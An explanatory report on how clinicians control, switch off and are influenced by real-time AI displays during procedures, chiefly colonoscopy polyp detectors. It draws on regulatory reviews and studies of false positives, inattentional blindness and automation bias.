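# Clinician control over AI decision-support displays during medical procedures

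## What does it mean to control an AI display during a procedure?

During a growing number of medical procedures, software analyses the live image or the patient's signals and presents its predictions in real time. These can take the form of a box around a patch of tissue, a coloured region over an organ, a risk score or a beep. The AI display is all of this output, and an overlay is the part drawn on top of the live image. Controlling the display means deciding whether, when and where its output appears. This is a smaller power than deciding what happens to the patient, though the two are easy to confuse.

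Colonoscopy is the main example because clinicians have used AI during it on live patients and researchers have studied the results. An endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube) guides the tube through the large intestine, inspects the wall, mostly while withdrawing the tube, and removes polyps, which are small growths. Adenomas are the most common precancerous polyps. In *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022) cite a 17% miss rate for adenomas, even with controlled bowel preparation. Manufacturers developed computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected abnormalities on a medical image, to reduce that rate.

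The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Van Berkel and colleagues cite an estimate that each one-percent rise in ADR lowers the risk of interval cancer, which is cancer found before the next examination is due, by 3%. A known flaw of ADR is that an endoscopist who finds one adenoma and hurries through the rest of the colon can score as well as one who searches all of it. The trial behind GI Genius, a polyp detector that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2021, therefore also counted adenomas per colonoscopy. Innolitics' *GI Genius* (2021) reproduces the FDA's review, which describes the device in some detail.

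### From the camera to the box

The camera at the tip of the endoscope feeds a video processor, which would normally send the picture straight to the monitor. The GI Genius unit sits between the processor and the monitor. It captures each frame, crops and resizes it, and runs it through a convolutional neural network, an image-recognition model trained on labelled recordings of colonoscopies. When the network finds a likely lesion, another part of the software draws a green box at that spot on the picture. Current versions also play a short sound.

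The test criteria in the FDA's review allow the picture to lag by at most 5.75 milliseconds and the box by at most 120. They also require every pixel to come through unchanged, except those under a marker. An overlay therefore always hides a little of the picture, even if it is only the strip under a thin green line.

A detection network computes a score for each candidate region, roughly a measure of how closely the region resembles the polyps in its training data, and the software draws a box only where the score passes a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false boxes around folds and bubbles but leaves more polyps unmarked, and lowering it does the reverse. To describe how good this tradeoff is, engineers plot the rate of correct marks against the rate of false ones as the threshold changes and measure the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.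 FDA (2026) reports an area of 0.826 for the current version of GI Genius, measured frame by frame.

The threshold also explains why boxes flicker. The image changes between frames as the camera tilts, the bowel contracts or water reflects light, so a region scoring near the threshold can gain a box, lose it and regain it a moment later. In tests on 150 recorded colonoscopies containing 338 polyps, the current GI Genius marked every polyp in at least one frame, but it marked only about 60% of the frames in which a polyp was visible.

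A mark on a real polyp is a true positive, and a mark or alert where nothing relevant is present is a false positive. Typical triggers of false positives are bubbles, mucus, and creases or small pouches (diverticula) in the bowel wall. GI Genius put false boxes on 1.79% of polyp-free frames in the same tests. The recordings average almost 39,000 frames each, so the FDA's figures work out to around 640 falsely marked frames per patient, or 20 to 25 seconds of false boxes at ordinary video speeds. About a quarter of all marked frames were false alarms. Polyps were present in 105 of the 150 recordings, and the share of false alarms would presumably be higher among patients with fewer polyps.

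Those seconds are spread across many short bursts of false marking. The FDA counts 97 per patient that last less than half a second, and 10 that last longer. Showing a box only after it has persisted would remove most of these bursts, but it would also delay the marking of real polyps. The 2021 review, as Innolitics reproduces it, contains figures for the first version of GI Genius. When every mark counted, however brief, the device caught 82% of polyps by the time the average expert watching the same clips had spotted them, with about 156 false targets per examination. When only marks lasting more than half a second counted, the false targets fell to about 10, but the share of polyps caught in time fell to 35%.

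Published false-positive figures vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a trial in which investigators reported 48 false alarms among 508 patients who had colonoscopy with CADe, counting only areas that the software traced continuously and the endoscopist judged not to be polyps. In the GI Genius trial, "false positive rate" meant the share of removed or biopsied lesions that the laboratory found not to be relevant polyps, which was 0.9% with the software and 1.2% without. Both measures are useful, but neither counts every false alert the endoscopist saw.

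### Why a live procedure differs from a stored scan

A radiologist reading a stored scan with AI can look at the image first, then call up the AI's marks, compare, and return later to a doubtful one. Van Berkel and colleagues call this turn-taking and contrast it with continuous interaction, in which the user's input is sustained over time and AI output can arrive at any moment. During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist steers continuously while the AI's boxes appear and disappear on the video she is using to steer.

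A physician performing a colonoscopy uses both hands. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, Heinlein (2026) observed eight colonoscopies in German hospitals, four of them with AI, and interviewed seven gastroenterologists. He describes a dark room where the patient lies sedated, one nurse steadies him, another handles the biopsy forceps, and everybody watches one monitor. The physician works the wheels and buttons of the control unit with her left hand, and both the control unit and the tube are in constant use. To reach a switch anywhere else, she must let go of something or ask someone. One physician switched off the AI's boxes on the monitor by reaching behind her to the equipment tower.

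An endoscopist can push the tube back in to inspect a fold again, but she will do so only if something prompts her. Once the tube is out, the examination is over, and a recording would be of little help because she could not use it to remove a polyp.

These conditions make timing matter in a way it does not for a stored image. In a reading room, radiologists can be asked to commit to an opinion before the AI marks appear. During a colonoscopy, the AI's box has often appeared and disappeared by the time the endoscopist has formed an independent view of a stretch of wall. In the 2021 tests, GI Genius marked polyps on average 1.27 seconds before the experts did. This head start makes the software useful, but it also means that an endoscopist who wants to look unaided has to arrange it beforehand.

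### The forms of control

The lightest intervention is to hide the AI output while the software keeps running. On GI Genius, the clinician can turn the markers on and off with a button on the front of the unit or an optional foot pedal. FDA's *510(k) Summary for GI Genius* (2023) describes this command as switching the overlay. The software also logs when the overlay goes on and off.

Disabling the function switches it off until someone switches it on again. Olympus, a Japanese manufacturer of endoscopes, sells a detector called ENDO-AID that runs on the OIP-1 unit. According to Olympus' *OIP-1 Endoscopy CAD System Instructions*, a button on the front panel switches detection on and off, and an indicator light shows whether it is on. A disabled detector and a hidden one can look identical on the monitor. The unit stays powered in both cases, and Olympus tells users in its quick guide to keep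 it on for all procedures, even those in which they will not use detection.

When a clinician pauses the display, the AI's output stops for a limited time and then returns by itself. ENDO-AID does something close to this when the endoscopist changes the lighting. Detection goes into standby when she switches to narrow-band imaging, which uses filtered blue light to examine tissue, and resumes when she returns to white light. The standby is a side effect of changing the light, whereas a true pause would let her stop the output directly, for half a minute for example.

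Sometimes the clinician wants fewer marks without turning them all off. ENDO-AID offers two detection types. Type A marks more potential polyps, while Type B, which Olympus suggests for users who prefer lower sensitivity, tends to suppress more false detections. Choosing Type B works much like raising the confidence threshold. Unlike the other forms of control, it doesn't show the clinician what it has removed, because a polyp left unmarked looks like any other unmarked stretch of bowel.

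Moving the AI's marks to a separate image clears the live picture without removing any marks. In Normal Mode, Olympus's ENDO-AID draws its boxes on a smaller sub-image, whose size and position the user can set. An endoscopist who wants to see exactly where a mark lies can switch on demand to Target Mode, which puts the boxes on the live picture. By default, the display returns to Normal Mode after a few seconds, but she can set the duration to unlimited, which makes the overlay permanent.

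To override an AI output, a clinician must see it and decide against it. A head of department told Heinlein about lesions that the team removed even though the AI had classed them as benign. The team did not need to change anything on the display to do this. Laboratory examination then showed that removal had been the right choice.

Automatic suppression differs from all of these because the clinician does not request it. The software withholds a prediction that it rates as likely to mislead. SKOUT, a polyp detector from the American company Iterative Health, stops drawing boxes when the light is too poor, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *SKOUT system* (2025). The boxes also stop when a surgical tool enters the picture. This case fits the definition less well because the purpose is to keep the view clear while the endoscopist cuts, but the boxes still disappear without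 a request.

### What is shown and what is done

In its announcement of GI Genius, *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*, the FDA leaves clinicians to judge whether a marked region really contains a lesion and how to manage it. Liu and Xu (2025) argue more generally in *Human-controllable AI* that people must keep the ability to reject or alter AI outputs in decisions that affect life and safety, and that AI should serve only as a support tool in high-risk work such as robotic surgery.

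An endoscopist who can't turn off the display can still reject its suggestions, because she decides what to remove. But the green boxes it draws affect where she looks before she makes that decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to rely on its absence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a clinician to biopsy healthy tissue because a box surrounded it. It can also lead her to miss a flat lesion because no box appeared, in which case she has no suggestion to reject. The FDA's 2021 review lists user overreliance as a possible cause of both kinds of error.

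Liu and Xu argue that, beyond a right of refusal, people must understand how a system reaches its output and be able to intervene in time for it to matter. For a live display, the second condition nearly amounts to an argument for a switch within reach. But it concerns effective intervention in general, and only clinical evidence can settle whether hiding a polyp detector's boxes improves decisions. Control over the display can also work against the patient, because a clinician who hides the boxes to think for herself also hides any that are correct.

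### Which procedures have live AI output, and what the products allow

Outside colonoscopy, the output takes several forms. In keyhole surgery, software can colour anatomical structures, or the zones where it is safe to cut, on the camera picture the surgeon watches. Under anaesthesia, a monitor can use the arterial pressure wave to score how likely blood pressure is to fall too low soon. In ultrasound-guided procedures, software can tint nerves and vessels while the anaesthetist steers a needle, or prompt the operator to move the probe. These differences matter for control because a coloured region can cover tissue the surgeon needs to see, while a number at the side of a monitor does not. With the number, clinicians may only want to silence the alarm.

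For polyp detectors, regulators' summaries and manufacturers' guides describe the controls fairly closely.

| Product | Output | What the clinician can change | What happens without a request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI Genius | Green boxes on the live picture, with a short sound | Markers on or off, by front-panel button or, on some models, foot pedal; sound volume | None listed | FDA, Innolitics |
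| SKOUT | Blue boxes on the live picture, no sound | A button that switches to the unprocessed picture | Boxes stop when a tool is in view or the light is poor | Innolitics |
| ENDO-AID | Boxes in a sub-image or on the live picture | Detection on or off; place of the boxes; detection type; number of markers, up to 10 | Standby under special light; optional start when a scope is connected | Olympus |

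Iterative Health lists the SKOUT button as a safety feature for software errors that spoil the video, but pressing it removes the boxes from the picture whatever the endoscopist's reason. An icon in the corner of the screen then changes from green to amber. The icon turns grey when a tool has stopped the boxes and red when there is an error, so the team can tell whether the detector has found nothing or is not marking at all.

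ENDO-AID lets a hospital assign its functions to a button on the endoscope or to a foot switch, so the endoscopist doesn't have to reach for the tower. When it is turned back on, it starts in Normal Mode, and an endoscopist who prefers boxes on the live picture has to press a second button to restore them. Olympus suggests that these users leave detection running, switch off the sub-image in Normal Mode, and toggle between that mode and the one with boxes on the live picture. This hides the boxes without disabling the detector. If the optional automatic start is enabled, a clinician who turned detection off for one patient may find it on again for the next.

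CADDIE, a newer detector with green squares and audio alerts, runs in the cloud and needs a network connection, according to the device record at Innolitics. If the connection dropped, the squares could presumably disappear without anyone choosing to turn them off.

The foot pedal for GI Genius was added because users asked for one. The FDA cleared it in 2023 as an optional accessory that does the same job as the front-panel button. A year later, FDA (2024) listed the pedal as available for the two older hardware models, Modules 100 and 200, but not for the new Module 300.

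## Why do clinicians switch AI output off?

During a colonoscopy at a large German hospital, a specialist turned the AI off at the equipment tower and carried on without it because its boxes were getting on her nerves. It had been marking one patch of bowel after another, and she had biopsied some and dismissed others with "That's nothing." A few minutes before turning it off, she had told visiting researchers that the AI was like "having 10 extra eyes", especially when her concentration faded after several procedures.

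Nothing in Heinlein's account suggests that she changed her mind about the software in those few minutes. She could think it useful in general and still not want it just then. Heinlein did his fieldwork in 2024. Besides the seven gastroenterologists, he interviewed an AI researcher who specialises in polyp detection. The physicians worked in four departments and had used GI Genius, ENDO-AID or Fujifilm's CAD EYE for between a few months and three years. All four AI-assisted colonoscopies he describes took place in one clinic, with ENDO-AID. A sample this small can show why physicians turn the AI off, but not how often.

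Heinlein sorts what he saw and heard into three modes of use. In technology-driven use, physicians let the boxes guide their attention and act on nearly all of them. One head of department said that examinations now take longer because the team has to biopsy every lesion the AI finds. In experience-driven use, physicians rely mainly on their own judgement and treat the boxes as suggestions. A resident estimated that a half-hour colonoscopy produces thousands of suggestions, many of which "you just have to quickly disregard". In interrupted use, the AI disturbs the physician so much that the examination stalls or she switches the software off. The modes overlap, and the same physician can move between them within one examination. The specialist who praised her extra eyes, for example, welcomed the boxes and then removed them within minutes.

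### What interrupts the examination

Displays can interrupt clinicians by presenting too much information at once. A resident complained to Heinlein about alarms, colours, sounds, and curves and bars going up and down, all of which the physician has to interpret at the same time. The complaint was about the display as a whole, so even a detector that made no mistakes could prompt it.

Clinicians also switch the output off when a box gets in the way. Once the endoscopist has found a polyp and wants to remove it, a second resident said, the marking is just an obstacle. The box is correct, but it gives her no new information and partly covers where she is about to cut. Heinlein also watched green boxes flicker over a syringe while a resident and a nurse struggled to inject saline under a doubtful patch of tissue. Some software hides the boxes automatically at this stage. In an editorial about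 it, *Fine‐tuning the artificial intelligence experience in endoscopy*, Siau and Berzin (2022) concede that some readers will find it unnecessary, since the endoscopist can turn the AI off with a simple button press. How easy this is depends on where the button is.

When the AI marked something surprising, staff wondered aloud what it was doing but left it on. A head of department said that the AI repeatedly picks up something the team did not expect, "and then you look". Heinlein's explanation is that staff think the software sees almost as well as an expert, so a strange mark might be right. The saline injection was part of such a case. The resident and the nurse doubted that the marked patch was a polyp, debated a biopsy, and then called in a specialist, who looked at the screen and said no. That mark took far more of the team's time than a box flashing over a fold, but nobody turned the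 AI off.

Going by these few cases, physicians turn the AI off when they lose patience with output they can't use, such as repeated boxes around bubbles or a box around a polyp they are already removing. Error alone does not seem to make them turn it off, because a doubtful mark can still be worth checking.

### What a false mark costs

False positives are among the most common complaints about polyp detectors. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature and reports averages of 0.07 to 0.2 per colonoscopy in clinical trials, but 26 to 27 in studies where researchers searched the videos for false marks. Some of those videos came from the same trials, but several of the trials had not counted brief flashes, and more than 90% of false marks last less than half a second. The FDA's count for the current GI Genius is higher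 still, at just over 100, perhaps because a frame-by-frame comparison detects flashes that a person watching the video would miss.

The best-known estimate of the time false marks take comes from Hassan and colleagues, who examined recordings from an earlier trial of GI Genius. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that they found 27.3 false marks per colonoscopy, and that only 5.7% of these made the endoscopist look further, for 4.8 seconds each. That is about one and a half extra looks and seven or eight seconds per patient, or roughly 1% of the time spent withdrawing the tube. This delay alone seems too short to explain why clinicians turn the boxes off.

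Hsieh and colleagues are not convinced that the burden of false marks is so small. In Hassan's sample of 40 of the trial's 342 AI-assisted examinations, withdrawals with more false marks tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5. However, the slowness may explain the marks, because a longer withdrawal gives the software more time to produce them. A better objection is that the trials used AI only during withdrawal. There are probably more false marks during insertion, before the endoscopist has washed and inflated the bowel, and their effect is unknown.

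The ratio of false marks to true ones may explain the irritation better than the time spent on false ones. Hsieh and colleagues report that in Hassan's analysis, false marks outnumbered true ones about 25 to 1. By contrast, only about a quarter of marked frames were false alarms in the FDA's tests. Both figures can be true because a box tends to stay on a real polyp while the endoscopist inspects it, whereas most false boxes vanish at once. But each new box draws the endoscopist's attention, and nearly all new boxes are false.

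Van Berkel and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such a call. They showed 14 ten-second clips from real colonoscopies to 21 endoscopists. Each clip had a circle, which marked a polyp in six clips and bubbles, mucus, a diverticulum or a creased stretch of wall in the other eight. An experienced endoscopist had placed the circles by hand to imitate an AI. Participants used a game controller's joystick to play each clip forwards or backwards, at up to one and a half times normal speed, and pressed one button for a polyp and another for anything else.

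Playback slowed abruptly about half a second after a circle appeared on a polyp, and 0.3 seconds after a false circle appeared. The immediate reaction was therefore similar whether the circle was right or wrong, but playback stayed slow for longer when there was a polyp. Because every clip contained a circle, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the circle from that of a suspicious-looking object coming into view.

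Participants took an average of 19.4 seconds to reach a correct decision and 27.1 seconds to reach a wrong one. Both times are longer than the clips, so people were pausing the video or going back. The wrong answers probably took longer because those cases were harder. Participants took longest on mucus and least time on diverticula, and some needed more than a minute to dismiss a false mark. Hassan's figure was much shorter, at 4.8 seconds, largely because the task was different. Van Berkel's participants had to judge every marked object, while an endoscopist at work lets most boxes pass without deciding anything.

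Consultants, the most senior doctors in the study, found the AI less beneficial and more of a hindrance than did specialist registrars, who are still in training. The same was true of people who had done more than 500 colonoscopies compared with less experienced people. Consultants and registrars differed less in behaviour than in opinion. Consultants took 20.1 seconds per decision and registrars 18.3, and professional role had no significant association with accuracy.

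The study also contains good evidence that false marks can be welcome. Participants rated the AI as much more beneficial when it marked a polyp, but they did not find it much more of a hindrance when it marked something else. When asked what they would do in a real examination, they chose to wash the area in 88% of the bubble viewings and to inspect more closely in 88% of the viewings of creased wall. One registrar said that wrongly flagged areas still deserve washing and a closer look as part of any thorough examination. A nurse endoscopist called the AI a deterrent against lazy endoscopy but worried about the time needed to confirm that a flagged area was normal. A consultant warned that with too many false positives "the endoscopist will stop using the system". They were all reacting to eight false marks in a single session, which is an easier test than two dozen flashes per patient over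 a full day's list. Van Berkel and colleagues note that opinions could change with long-term use.

Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, tested whether the number of false marks matters on live patients. The same group of endoscopists in Seoul used two experimental detectors, both of which had caught every polyp in benchmark tests. One had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and the other 0.6%. The endoscopists found adenomas in 44.3% of patients without AI, 50.4% with the lower-rate detector and 43.4% with the higher-rate one. The higher-rate detector also produced about ten times as many false marks lasting between a tenth of a second and a second, long enough to notice. The detectors may have differed in other ways, but if the false marks explain the result, an endoscopist who turns off a detector that produces many of them may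 lose very little. Chung and colleagues suggest that fewer than 10 false positives per colonoscopy would help adoption, though they base that number on their own experience and did not test it.

The number of false marks an endoscopist sees also depends on the product and its settings. Troya and colleagues ran several detectors on the same recordings in *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*. The second version of GI Genius put false boxes on 3.80% of frames, compared with 2.75% for the first. ENDO-AID put them on 2.52% of frames in its sensitive Type A setting and 0.63% in Type B. Switching to Type B removed three quarters of the false frames, but it also reduced the share of polyp frames in which the software marked the polyp from 66% to 53%.

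### How often clinicians leave it off

When endoscopists are free to choose, how often they use AI polyp detection varies widely. *Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy* (Nehme, Coronel and colleagues, 2023) followed the introduction of GI Genius at a large American referral centre, where each endoscopist decided whether to activate it. They activated it in 52.1% of colonoscopies. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) studied the same product at Stanford, where its use was also at the endoscopist's discretion. Endoscopists there used it in 1,008 of 1,037 colonoscopies (97.2%).

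The detector's false marks alone can hardly explain such a large difference between two hospitals that both used it. At Stanford, the researchers had taped small signs to the monitors reminding staff to consider turning the AI on, and a technician noted for every colonoscopy whether the endoscopist had used it. The devices were also on loan for only three months, so the colonoscopists may still have been curious about them when the trial ended. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports that staff at Wenzhou Central Hospital in China turned the AI on at the start of each workday, so endoscopists there had to act only if they wanted it off.

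*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the Stanford colonoscopists after the trial. The false boxes bothered 43% of them, and twelve (57%) had turned off the sound. Yet 72% wanted the same detector for all their colonoscopies, and several were disappointed when the devices went back. Muting the sound removed one irritation but kept the boxes, which may have helped keep use so high.

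Opinion of the AI at Nehme's hospital worsened with experience. In *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues (2025) report that the share who worried that the AI was too distracting rose from 25% in the survey before use to 59% in the survey after, and the share who worried about false positives rose from 69% to 82%. Rex, in *Another Real-World U.S. Trial of Computer-Aided Detection Fails To Impress*, adds that the share who expected it to raise the ADR fell from 62.5% to 23.5%. The surveys were small, with 16 people before and 17 after, so the rise in distraction is a change from four people to ten. The second survey also covered only those who had activated the AI, which leaves out anyone who disliked the idea enough never to try it. Many of those surveyed, like the German specialist, liked the AI even though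 they found it annoying, and 71% valued the reassurance that they had missed nothing.

### Who turns it off, and when

*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of which clinicians stop using the AI. It draws on interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp detectors. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert and reported no overload. Mid-career endoscopists took considerable time to adapt, then learned to ignore false marks and kept the AI as a safety net. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it. Several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved, and found it as disruptive as before.

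Barkun and colleagues attribute this to trust. The experienced endoscopists said that the detector rarely showed them a polyp they had overlooked, and that many alerts concerned growths too minor to matter. They faced the same distractions as their younger colleagues, but the detector helped them less. Barkun and colleagues also suggest that age-related changes in thinking make a new stream of signals harder to absorb, but they took that idea from earlier literature and did not test it in the interviews. The study had only 13 participants across three career stages, and Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

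Other evidence points the opposite way. Soleymanjahi and colleagues reviewed 13 surveys of 1,538 clinicians and found that about 80% were interested in using AI. In two European surveys, senior doctors were more positive about AI than junior ones. In a Chinese survey, 82% of chief and associate chief physicians were highly accepting of it, compared with 50% of other physicians. Rex reports that endoscopists at Nehme's hospital with a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) activated the AI more often than those with a low one. At Stanford, enthusiasm did not vary significantly with ADR.

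Some of this disagreement arises because some studies surveyed willingness to use AI while others recorded actual use. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, a survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, almost half of endoscopists felt that AI detection lengthened procedures, yet more than 80% said they would use it when available. At Nehme's hospital, where it was available, endoscopists used it about half the time. Barkun's late-career group had also tried the software before giving it up, so their account is more informative about switching off than any statement of interest. Seniority alone still looks like a poor predictor. Some of the least experienced clinicians also work without AI, because their departments expect trainees to learn without it first.

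All the usage figures are counts per examination, so they also don't distinguish an endoscopist who left the AI on throughout from one who turned it off after ten minutes, as the German specialist did. Interviews suggest that endoscopists are likely to turn it off during a removal or after a run of useless boxes. No published log appears to show how often they turn live AI off partway through, at what stage they do it, or how long it stays off. GI Genius's logs may already contain the raw data.

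## What can go wrong while the AI display stays on?

A clinician who is irritated by false boxes can switch the display off. But a display that stays on can also lead to errors that she doesn't notice, so she would have no reason to switch it off. She may overlook something in plain view because she is following the display, or give up a correct opinion because the AI contradicts it. In surgery, she may cut in the wrong place because the guide on her screen is a few millimetres off.

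### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on something else. It happens even without an AI overlay. In an experiment with stored chest scans, 20 of 24 radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

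An overlay might make this worse by giving the clinician something else to concentrate on. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, tested this with 32 surgeons and trainees, who steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver's head. Seventeen saw the ordinary camera picture, and the other 15 saw it with the outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, drawn over it. Nobody had told either group about two things close to the target, a loose screw and an optic nerve hanging into the sinus, which is a critical complication.

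Participants with the overlay navigated more accurately, finishing a median of 2.1 mm from the target, compared with 4.1 mm for those without it. But only one of the 15 participants with the overlay noticed the screw, and none noticed the nerve. Of the 17 without it, 12 noticed at least one of the two.

These detection rates depend on how the researchers asked. They asked each participant four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual at first, so even the surgeons with the plain picture were not very alert to surprises. Some may also have said they noticed the screw because the question suggested it. But both groups heard the same questions, and prompting alone can hardly explain a gap of 12 of 17 against one of 15.

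In a follow-up published in 2014, the same team tested whether the position of the guidance mattered. Fifty ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents did a similar exercise with the same two surprises. Half had the overlay, and half had a plain picture with the navigation information on a second monitor. Fifteen of the 25 with the second monitor noticed the screw, compared with eight of the 25 with the overlay. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. Navigation was no better with the overlay this time, presumably because both groups had the same information. These results favour arrangements like ENDO-AID's sub-image.

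A third experiment is less encouraging about separate screens. Fifty medical students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope searched a model head for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, while a surgical clip lay in view. Nine of the ten who had no guidance noticed the clip, compared with four of ten with guidance on a separate screen, two of ten with an always-on solid overlay, four of ten with an always-on wire mesh, and four of ten with a partly transparent overlay that appeared on demand. Groups of ten are too small to rank the displays, but only 14 of the 40 people with some form of guidance noticed the clip. Guidance may therefore absorb attention wherever it appears, and an on-demand control may not help much if the user keeps calling it up throughout the procedure.

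The best evidence that overlays need not distract surgeons is a 2015 experiment in which 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of a robotic kidney operation. About a third saw the video with no overlay, a third with a wireframe overlay and a third with a solid one. To vary mental load, the researchers had some participants in each group count instrument movements while the others only watched. A swab was visible at the edge of the scene and a suture in the centre.

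The overlays made no significant difference to whether people noticed the swab or the suture. Seven of 24 people noticed the swab with the plain video, seven of 24 with the wireframe and five of 25 with the solid overlay. For the suture, the figures were 22 of 24, 22 of 24 and 22 of 25. Mental load had a large effect, but only on noticing the swab, which was at the edge of the picture. Three of the 39 people who were counting noticed it, compared with 16 of the 34 who were only watching. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture.

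It is reassuring that the lines themselves didn't stop people from seeing a swab. The result is less reassuring about using the lines to navigate, because nobody in the experiment was operating or had to follow them, whereas Dixon's participants were steering by the overlay. The 2015 researchers offered a different explanation for the discrepancy. In the earlier experiments, participants with an overlay had to keep a tracked probe in view of a camera, and this extra work may have used up their attention.

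If workload is the cause, a better system should reduce the problem. *Enhancing Surgical Vision*, a review of overlays in ear, nose and throat surgery, gives some support for this. In one cadaver study it describes, an overlay cut average operating time from 105 to 88 minutes, and the surgeons rated the work as less mentally demanding than with conventional navigation. In another study in the review, an overlay increased the confidence of 97% of participants. These are real benefits, but a surgeon who feels less burdened and more confident may still miss a screw, and ratings of workload and confidence would not reveal the error.

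The overlays in the attention experiments showed anatomy that the researchers already knew, not AI predictions, and the participants had no reason to doubt them. Current products now resemble those experiments more closely, though. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes TESSA, a system for keyhole surgery on joints. Its AI builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy from a preoperative MRI or CT scan, and the system lays the model over the live video. To the surgeon, the model would look much like Dixon's outlines, but the AI could have drawn it wrongly.

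The findings carry over less well to polyp detection. A polyp box is small and usually brief, and most of the time there is no box on the screen. More importantly, the endoscopist is looking for polyps, so missing one that the software fails to mark is not strictly inattentional blindness. The experiments are more relevant to things she is not looking for, such as an inflamed stretch of bowel or a change on the patient's monitor. Her mental load is probably high too, because she is steering with both hands while deciding which boxes to dismiss. It is unclear whether endoscopists miss more of these incidental findings when they use AI, because the trials mostly counted polyps.

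### Following the AI when it is wrong

Studying automation bias requires a different kind of experiment, which records what clinicians thought before they saw the AI's answer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) report one on Barrett's oesophagus in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Even experts find early cancers and precancerous patches there hard to see. The AI marks suspicious areas with a heatmap on the endoscopic image.

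Twenty-two endoscopists from 12 centres, including four experts in the condition, judged 96 recorded videos in two rounds. Just under half of the videos showed no cancerous or precancerous change. The researchers divided the videos into two blocks. The endoscopists judged one block first without AI and then with it, and the other block in the opposite order. They could rewatch a video and change their answer within a round. The table uses counts from Roser and colleagues and pairs each endoscopist's answers to the same video without and with AI.

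| Answer without AI | Answer with AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 154 | 79 |

The right-hand column shows the cases in which the AI was wrong. In 70 of them the endoscopist had the right answer without the AI, and in 20 (29%) she abandoned it after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the endoscopist had been wrong, she corrected herself in 86 of 240 cases (36%). The endoscopists were only a little more willing to follow good advice than bad. The videos the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, which would make bad advice more tempting. Even so, the AI seems to have helped mainly because it was right far more often than wrong, and much less because the endoscopists could tell when to trust it.

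Ordinary second thoughts can't explain most of the 20 correct diagnoses that endoscopists gave up when the AI was wrong. When the AI agreed with a correct diagnosis, they switched away from it in only 11 of 640 cases. Experts gave up five of their 18 correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, almost the same proportion as the other endoscopists, who gave up 15 of 52. Eighteen cases from four experts is a small sample, but Roser and colleagues also found no significant difference in overreliance between the groups.

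The same table provides the strongest reply to worries about automation bias, because too little reliance on the AI was the larger problem on these videos. The endoscopists were right in 69% of the paired judgements without AI and 74% with it, while the AI itself was right in 85%. An endoscopist who copied it every time would have scored well above the average participant. The endoscopists lost far more correct diagnoses by ignoring correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The balance would be different for a less accurate AI, or for patients unlike those it was trained on.

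Endoscopists could also have used the heatmap's stability as a clue to whether the AI was right. A steady heatmap suggests that the AI's output is consistent from frame to frame, while a flickering one suggests a borderline case. Roser and colleagues called a prediction stable if the heatmap stayed on screen continuously for more than three seconds. Stable predictions accompanied 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Training could teach endoscopists to be suspicious of a flickering heatmap, though the trial did not test this.

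Endoscopists' confidence is a poorer guide to whether a changed answer is right. On a scale from 0 to 9, average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 when they changed a wrong answer to a right one. It also rose, from 2.8 to 3.8, when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, although with only 31 such changes the increase was not statistically significant. These endoscopists had been unsure at first, and nothing suggests that they felt less sure afterwards. In the half of the trial where the AI came first, removing it lowered confidence but not accuracy. Accuracy may have held up partly because participants had already seen those videos with the AI's help.

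The participants did not feel distracted either. Sixteen of the 22 completed a survey and rated how often the AI was disruptive at 1.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). This is evidence that the heatmap was not a nuisance, at least for people sitting at a screen with no patient and no instrument to steer. But a display can mislead without being disruptive, and endoscopists are less likely to turn it off if they find it pleasant to use.

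Polyp detectors pose a similar problem, but the endoscopist has only seconds to react to a box. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 10 novices and 11 people with colonoscopy experience wore eye-tracking glasses while they watched 29 colonoscopy clips. Each person watched every clip twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes from GI Genius and once without. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only false marks. Unlike Van Berkel's experiment, this design can isolate the effect of a mark, because the same person saw the same stretch of bowel with and without boxes.

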